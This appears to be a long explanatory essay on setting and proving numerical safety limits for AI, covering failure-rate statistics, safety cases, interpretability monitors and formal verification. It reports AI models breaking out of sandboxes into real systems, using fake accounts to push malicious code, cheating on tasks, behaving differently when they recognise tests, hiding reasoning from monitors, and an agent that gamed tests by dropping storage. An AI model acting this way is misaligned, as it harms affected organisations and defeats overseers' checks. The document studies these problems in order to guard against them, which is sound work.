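Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that governments never decided how much risk from AI to accept, and that AI developers and safety organisations set their own, weaker rules instead. They call this "safety revisionism". For example, one aim in developers' safety frameworks is that a model should not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". An engineer can't test this without knowing what counts as a catastrophe, how likely it may be and where people will use the model.

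They think misleading safety terms do the most damage in military use. Terms such as "safety case" suggest that a system meets established military standards, so the officials responsible for its risks may approve it without realizing that it doesn't. Company secrecy and military classification make the mistake harder to discover. Military rules can also become models for civilian ones, so a low safety threshold for a drone may later lead to a low one for a power station.

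One of their examples is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to evaluate generative AI. They say it relied on general capability tests, and that the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation. They also describe how Israeli forces in Gaza used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that such models handled Arabic poorly. Errors could then pass into other systems that recommended targets. One algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data and did not account for children without phones.

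Some people would accept an AI system that performed as well as an average human. Khlaaf and West reject this threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than humans do. That is a strong objection to using average human performance as the only test. But a ministry choosing between a drone and a human crew needs to know which would kill more bystanders, and the Patriot crews' record suggests that the human crew won't always be safer.

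Some of the proposals for nuclear thresholds came from the industry and its research institute, although Khlaaf and West describe the thresholds as the product of broad democratic deliberation. Starr proposed his limits while at the Electric Power Research Institute, which carries out research for the electricity industry, and according to the NRC's history he wanted to rely heavily on the industry's financial interest in safety. An industry association and a reactor company also proposed numbers. A public regulator then compared the proposals, heard outside views and made the decision, which partly supports Khlaaf and West's description.

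Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they associate a focus on societal risk with autocracy. The NRC set goals for both individual and societal risk, and giving large accidents extra weight, as its advisers proposed, would have made the rules stricter. Khlaaf and West don't propose a threshold for AI, but want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to negotiate one, including how many deaths to accept.

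### Why the old scales fit AI badly

Engineers derive a machine's acceptable failure rate from its use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website from the time of GPT-4, argues that developers can't grade language models as carmakers grade brakes. Nobody knows everything a model can do, so the severity of its failures is unclear, and a model has few separate parts that engineers could assess individually. The essay recommends responding to this uncertainty with caution rather than a looser threshold, much as biologists study a virus of unknown danger in the most secure laboratories.

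Like Wood and colleagues, Khlaaf and West want assessors to examine each use of a model separately. This works for the drone because the ministry knows what the stop is for and can estimate how often operators will need it. It does not help a company that must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how millions of customers will use it.

Failure rates describe random accidents, so they do not measure the risk of deliberate misuse. A stop that fails once in 25,000 ordinary uses may fail every time against an enemy who has discovered how to block it. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, so the nuclear precedent provides no number for misuse.

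Loss of control to an AI system is also hard to place on these scales. There is no long record of such events from which to calculate a rate, and copies of one model share the same flaws, so thousands of them could fail together. The severity categories are of little help either, because MIL-STD-882 puts an accident that kills one person in the same category, catastrophic, as one that kills a million.

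Khlaaf and West dismiss many of these dangers as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before two models broke into AISI's simulated company network in late 2026. Assessors can use such tests to measure some of the abilities that could cause a disaster, but not the probability of one.

Many developers use capability thresholds instead of failure rates. A developer tests whether a model can carry out a specified dangerous task and must add safeguards if it can. The main argument for this approach is that the developer doesn't have to predict how often criminals will try to misuse the model or how many people they would harm.

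A capability threshold is a workable way to decide when a system needs safeguards, but it doesn't settle how reliable they must be. If a model can break into company networks, someone still has to decide whether its safeguards may fail once in 100 attacks or once in a million. The drone needs a limit on how often it may fail to stop, whatever its capabilities, because even a drone with very modest abilities can kill people if it ignores a command to stop.

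### Numbers proposed for advanced AI

*Affirmative safety* proposed in 2024 that regulators set risk thresholds for advanced AI and that developers prove they meet them. Its illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and for major harm from AI-enabled biological weapons or cyberattacks, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The limits had no unit of time. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for each developer would allow ten developers a combined risk of about 0.5% over 50 years. If the limit applied to each new model instead, the total would depend on how many models the developers released.

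In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that developers estimate the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI. They called this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first atomic bomb test after colleagues put the chance of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark estimated that the Compton constant for a race to build such an AI was above 90%. A regulator would still have to set a limit on it.

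The distinction between individual and societal risk matters most for limits of this kind. If a loss of control killed everyone, a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 would expose each person to a tenth of the risk Starr set as the upper limit for a nuclear plant. Across a world population of about eight billion, that is an average of 80,000 deaths a year.

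## Evidence from testing and safety cases

Once a regulator has set a limit on failures, the manufacturer has to show that its machine stays below it. The most direct way is to press the stop button many times and count the stops that take longer than two seconds. This is practical for a limit of one failure in 100, but not for the much lower failure rates that regulators require of airliners.

### The rule of three

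Suppose each stop fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* stops in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, an assessor finds the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

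After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. "95% confident" means that if the rate were any higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*.

To show that the warehouse robot's stop fails less than once in 10,000 times, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single robot doing one trial a minute, day and night, would take three weeks. If one stop fails, the total rises to about 47,000, with no further failures allowed. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have changed the robot and should start the trials again.

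Showing through testing alone that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take 342 years to log those hours, so aircraft makers have to combine smaller tests with engineering arguments. Suppose a robot has two stop circuits, either of which can halt it. If each fails at most once in 100 stops, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 10,000. The manufacturer can then run 300 trials on each circuit instead of 30,000 on the whole robot. But testing the circuits separately can't show that their failures are independent. If they share a battery, for example, a flat battery disables both, and an engineer has to rule this out by examining the design.

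### Mileage and driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a developer would need to drive them for 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and measuring their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

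Testing for more common events takes much less driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, which the fleet could cover in about two months. An assessor of the warehouse robot could similarly record how long each stop takes, not just whether it meets the deadline. If many stops take 1.9 seconds, a few hundred trials will show that the robot has almost no margin. However, ordinary stopping times may not reveal a fault that disables the brakes completely, just as a low injury rate may not reveal a rare and deadly defect in a car.

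### Why the arithmetic is optimistic for AI

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the assessor notices every failure. A manufacturer who runs one scenario 30,000 times may learn little more than from running it once, because the software may respond the same way each time.

Stix and colleagues describe a system's planned use in terms of its deployment context (its task and surroundings), its affordances (the resources through which it can act) and its permissions. A change in any of these can make earlier test results irrelevant. A robot that passed its tests with a fixed map might behave differently once staff let it redraw the map.

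Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

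If an assessor detects only a share *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no observed failures rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). For example, if the logs catch 80% of late stops, the robot would need 37,500 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same limit.

Tests are much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, it asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*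 (2026). Forty-three runs were enough to expose this behaviour, but if none of them had shown it, the true rate could still have been as high as 7%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

An adversary chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Suppose one radio message in a billion disables the drone's stop circuit. Thirty thousand random trials have a 0.003% chance of including it, but an enemy who finds it once can send it to every drone in the fleet. The UK government said in its December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model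 generations. This shows that bypasses had become harder to find, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

Updates are a problem because each one produces a system that nobody has tested in exactly that form. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Some versions may also get less outside testing than others. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release, the first time the institute had been left out of such tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026). A standard could require a manufacturer to repeat the stop trials after any update that could affect the stop, which would give the manufacturer a good reason to keep the stop circuit separate from the model.

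### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a brake, a language model can often tell when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

If a model often suspects that it is being tested, the rule of three could give a much weaker bound on its failure rate. Suppose a model might ignore a stop command only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 96% of 30,000 trials. Only the other 1,200 trials are informative, so a perfect record shows that the failure rate is below about one in 400 instead of one in 10,000. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

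Recent models have produced good test results, but it is unclear how much of this is because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

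A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can strongly affect a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work.

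An assessor could test a stop command the same way, by running each scenario with and without signs of a test and comparing how often the model stops. If the results differ, the assessor should rely on the worse result. Issuing the command unannounced during ordinary work would be better still, provided stopping at that moment is safe.

### A safety case for an advanced model

Because tests leave so many assumptions open, engineers in several industries set out the assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. They break this claim into smaller ones and link each to evidence. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, so an inspector doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.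 *Affirmative safety* proposes that AI developers meet the same burden with evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this structure, although it doesn't have the name. One part deals with misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, in high-stakes settings. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and makes eight claims:

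1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
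7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Four lines of evidence support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of the training these models received, and tests of their alignment. Based on each one alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent.

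Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose the first three lines of evidence leave a 20% chance of severe misalignment, and the alignment tests catch 80% of severely misaligned models and pass every good one. If a model passes, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

If misaligned models recognise the tests and behave well in them, a pass provides no information, so the chance remains 20%. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

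A safety case for the robot would need its own claims, because this argument would not show that the robot stops within two seconds. The argument also describes the risk only as "low", which can't be compared with a limit of one in 10,000. Finally, it concerns catastrophes, but a robot run by a well-aligned model can still hit a warehouse worker if the radio fails.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
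|---|---|---|
| The command reaches the brakes within half a second | 30,000 timed stops in the warehouse | New equipment interferes with the radio |
| The brakes halt the robot in another 1.5 seconds | Trials with a full load on a wet floor | The brakes wear out, or the company carries heavier loads |
| The model can't interfere with the stop circuit | Wiring diagrams and inspection of the code | An update lets the model change the radio settings |
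| A halted robot is in a safe state | A list of hazards in each aisle | The robot halts in front of a fire exit |

More trials would add little support for the claim about interference, because the model may never try to interfere during a test. Evidence about the design, including formal proof, would support this claim better. The drone's case is weaker in the last row, because a hovering drone is safe only for a limited time. Its case must also explain what happens when an enemy jams the command. The trials in the first row would not cover this unless the testers jammed the command too.

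### The dispute over AI safety cases

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have redefined engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" until little of the original methods is left. Anthropic's argument would not satisfy them, because it has no agreed numerical limit and is not confined to a single use.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes catastrophic risks from AI far more seriously than they do, has a similar complaint. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He wants Anthropic to say which test score would have triggered a stricter rating for biological risks. He tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, so he objects more to the method than to that conclusion.

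Outside reviewers provide only a partial check. METR drafted its own summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft. Anthropic also supplied some of the information METR relied on.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that a written argument shows critics which assumptions to check and can be revised when new evidence appears. Anthropic's argument shows that its conclusion depends on models not recognising tests, which a list of test scores wouldn't reveal. After the cybersecurity incidents, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This is a small change on a vague scale, and it came only after models had broken into real systems, but it shows that the argument was open to revision.

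Traditional safety cases haven't always been rigorous either. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, so the work had become a paperwork exercise.

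Khlaaf and West are right that most published arguments about advanced models fall well short of what an engineer would accept for a brake. This is a better reason to demand more from safety cases than to abandon them. A standard could require the developer to name the use, state the limit as a number and submit the evidence to a reviewer it can't overrule. The defence ministry buying the drone can easily meet the first two demands, but the third is harder because the ministry would normally be reviewing its own drone.

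### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its output. This could help them detect when a model recognizes a test, since its written output may not show it. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* found no example of research on models' inner mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The tools have improved since then, but they still cannot fully explain a large model.

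Researchers have changed their aims accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven co-authors described how their team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on catching unwanted behaviour as it happens and finding its causes afterwards. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

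Such tools are becoming more important because developers can learn less from what models write. Developers often have one AI model check another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic has already used interpretability to measure test recognition. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out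 that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an assessor knows that the test results need correcting but not by how much.

The tools for examining models are still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. It groups similar internal states and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. The researchers ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

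Before relying on such a tool, an assessor should test it too. *Affirmative safety* suggests giving the testers 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive, and checking whether they can identify the deceptive ones by examining their internals when all the models behave identically. Suppose five of the models secretly ignore stop commands on a certain date. A tool that catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would flag four of the five, along with nine or ten good models. Its results would be a useful reason to investigate further, but poor evidence for rejecting a model and worse evidence for approving one.

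The warehouse robot needs little of this evidence if its stop signal bypasses the model. The patrol drone, however, might need its model to choose where to land after the stop command. A monitor on the model's internal activity could signal the simpler autopilot to take over, but the safety case would have to include the monitor's failures to detect a problem among the ways the stop can fail.

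## Formal proof that a system is controllable

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a formal model, an exact description of a system, has a precisely stated property. It can sometimes establish what trials can't, such as that a robot's AI model is unable to interfere with the robot's stop circuit, because a proof covers every sequence of events that the formal model allows, rather than only the stops that somebody tries.

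### Proving the two-second stop

A simplified version of the robot's state table has three states: running, stopping and safe. A stop command moves the robot from running to stopping and then to safe, where it stays until a controller releases it. Time passes in ticks of a tenth of a second. The command takes one to five ticks to reach the brakes, which then take 10 to 15 ticks to halt the robot. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the requirement is

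G(stop → F≤20 safe)

G means "at every moment" and F≤20 means "at some moment within the next 20 ticks". The formula therefore requires the robot to reach the safe state within two seconds of every stop command.

A model checker is a program that checks such a formula against everything the formal model allows. It starts with the running robot, lists every situation that could exist one tick later, and repeats this for each new situation until it finds no more. Here it finds 82 situations: one in which the robot is running and nobody has sent a command, five in which a command is on its way, 75 in which the robot is braking, and one in which it is safe. There are 75 braking situations because the brakes can engage at five different moments and may have been working for 0 to 14 ticks. The latest braking situation comes 19 ticks after the command, so the robot is always safe within 20 ticks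 of the command.

If the radio could take six ticks, the checker would find a case where the robot is still braking when two seconds have passed. It would then print the sequence of events that led to it, so the engineers would know what to fix.

The number of possible situations grows very quickly as machines are added. Eight machines that can affect one another, each with 82 possible situations, have 82⁸ combinations, or about two quadrillion. Checking programs reduce the work by treating many situations as one, or by proving something about each part and combining the results.

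### What the proof assumes

| Part | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | The command reaches the brakes within half a second | An enemy jams the signal |
| Motors and brakes | The motors cut out and the brakes halt any permitted load within 1.5 seconds | The brake pads wear out |
| Wheel sensor | A reading of zero means the robot has halted | The wheels lock on a wet floor and the robot slides |
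| Clock | Each tick lasts a tenth of a second | The clock runs slow |
| Processor and memory | The computer runs the program as written | An attacker flips bits in memory |

The last row describes a real problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

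They also give a simple way to allow for a faulty formal model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million, a stop lasting 20 ticks fails at most 0.002% of the time, which would meet the drone's limit of 0.004%. For a property that must hold throughout an eight-hour shift, or 288,000 ticks, the guaranteed probability falls to 75%.

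Testers still have to measure *ε*. By the rule of three, showing that it is at most one in a million would take three million ticks without a fault, or 150,000 stops. A proof therefore doesn't shorten the trials of the brakes and the radio. It helps mainly with software, where a fault may appear only after a rare message or sequence of events that trials would probably miss.

### Guaranteed safe AI and proof-carrying code

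Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the robot, these are the description of the brakes and radio, the two-second formula, and the model checker.

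Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Tools that search automatically for inputs that cause failures reach levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, and a formal proof reaches level 9. Specifications go up to level 7, which would include everything people might want in every context. The two-second formula is only level 3, because it covers one limited property that engineers can write by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware with a remotely operated kill switch among the tasks that need no complex specification.

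*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The computer scientist George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s. Under the proposal, AI would discover useful algorithms and write them as proof-carrying code, and provably compliant hardware would run only that code.

For the patrol drone, the defence ministry could store the two-second rule in a protected chip. The manufacturer's AI would write new flight software, along with a proof that a stop command always locks the weapon in time. Before loading this or any later update, the chip would check each step of the proof. If any step failed, the drone would keep its old software. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a correct checker rejects any false proof. A proof can take an enormous search to find but is easy to check.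 Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines long.

The hardware is less advanced. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems. A drone's chip can erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but an enemy could then disable the drone by setting off the detector.

They also expect most deployed code won't be neural networks. Other AI systems would work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. This step looks harder than it did in 2023, now that leading interpretability teams have turned away from reverse-engineering whole models.

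Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They reason that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This reasoning holds for software on a fully described computer. But a drone may be safe in practice even though its engineers can't prove it, for instance because their description of the wind is too pessimistic.

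### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to run advanced AI in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that enforced mathematical safety guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only this way.

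ARIA has largely given up that plan. In November 2025 it stopped the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because ordinary AI models were likely to gain the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, the new director, revised the programme's aims in May 2026, and writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

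The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, the category that includes robots and drones, although existing projects continue. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new projects sharing £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, with targets that include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call in which teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate group attacks each system they verify.

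Ammann still wants to extend the tools to physical control as they mature. The programme ends in late 2027, so it will probably produce evidence about isolating an AI agent from other software before it produces any about stopping a drone.

### Undecidability

No verifier can examine any program and always correctly determine whether it obeys stop commands. Suppose one existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, ignores the next stop command if the answer is "obeys", and stops if the answer is "disobeys". The verifier would be wrong about this program in either case.

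*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. It also relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes this use of Rice's theorem and finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being contained.

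Even if the impossibility result is correct, it applies only to a verifier that must give an answer for every program. A drone that loads only software with a valid proof doesn't need such a verifier. It would reject the opponent's program because the program would have no proof. It would also reject some safe programs that nobody had managed to prove safe, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a weapon.

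Melo and colleagues similarly propose building systems only from parts and operations that developers have already proved. They warn that loops can break the guarantee, because an agent that keeps calling a language model may never finish, even if a length limit ensures that each reply does. To prevent this, they suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

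Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. He accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed system at one moment, although it may take far too long. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. He adds that using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor would be just as hard to verify.

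Proof-carrying code avoids this by requiring a new proof for each new version before it runs. The supervisor is then a short proof checker, which doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifice is small for a drone, which doesn't need to rewrite its software during flight, but it could be large for a company that wants its AI to improve itself quickly.

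### Large neural networks

A network that reads a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. More efficient methods group inputs for which the network behaves in a simple way, but large language models are still far too big for these methods.

Engineers can instead put a small, verified controller around the network. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers their combined behaviour. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an approved one. After a stop command, the robot's filter would replace every motor command with "brake", so the proof would hold whatever the network did.

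The backup controller is small enough for engineers to use a certificate, in this case a quantity that keeps falling until the system is safe. For the robot, that quantity can be speed. If each tick of braking slows the robot by at least 0.134 metres per second, it will stop from 2 metres per second within 15 ticks. For more complicated systems, AI can search for a suitable quantity and a simple program can check it.

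The backup can still fail if the network has already driven the robot to within a metre of a worker at full speed, because the brakes can't then prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to restrict the network before anyone sends a stop command. With a half-second delay and 1.5 seconds of braking, a robot at speed *v* needs 1.25*v* metres to stop, so the monitor should allow that speed only when the path is clear for at least that distance. This prevents collisions with stationary objects if the robot measures the distance correctly. If another neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the proof again depends on a component that nobody has verified.

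### Defining harm and resistance

A verifier needs an exact specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, since people can disagree about whether somebody has been harmed. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but that measure may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it.

Resistance to control is similarly hard to define. A robot that drives behind steel shelving may be fetching a box or escaping the radio signal, and its movements could be identical in both cases. A standard could avoid the question of motive by requiring that the AI model be unable to change the radio settings or the stop circuit, and that the brakes start after half a second without a signal. Engineers can prove both properties, but neither would prevent an AI from persuading the supervisor not to press the stop button.

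### When the world model is wrong

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that people can't get strong guarantees about the physical world. Its main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay attributes roughly 20% of that risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

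One reader replied that the essay attacks broader claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. For example, the essay discusses simulating whole human bodies to prove that a piece of DNA is harmless, whereas a more modest goal is to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second point is a good argument for using formal models in a standard, because an assessor can test each assumption and the machine can monitor some of them while it runs. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to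 cover every plan.

The essay allows that guarantees about approximate behaviour over short periods may be possible. Such guarantees may be enough for a two-second stop on a warehouse floor.

### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs about software took so much labour that few organisations attempted them. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

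AI now does much of this kind of work in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with new results, on which its models had spent an average of three hours each, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a Lean proof with its result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (discussed in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook, 2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

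The same tools can check software. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always returns the original data, whereas testing could show this only for the files tested.

Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept a proof of a false statement, and an AI may also prove a different theorem from the one it claims. A regulator would therefore need to compare the formal statement with the requirement, and could run the proof through a second, independent checker.

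As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed every test, and it would also have satisfied a formal specification that left out the storage requirement. The two-second formula has a similar gap, because a robot that never leaves the safe state satisfies it. A standard would also need to require that the robot run when a controller releases it. An AI can write both the code and the proof in a few hours, but somebody still has to measure how long the brakes take to stop the robot on a wet warehouse floor.

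### The largest verified systems

The best-known examples are still small compared with a large AI model, and each proof covers a limited property.

| System | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, an operating-system kernel | The C code behaves as its specification requires | Faults in the hardware |
| CompCert, a compiler for C | The compiled program behaves like the original code | Mistakes in the original code |
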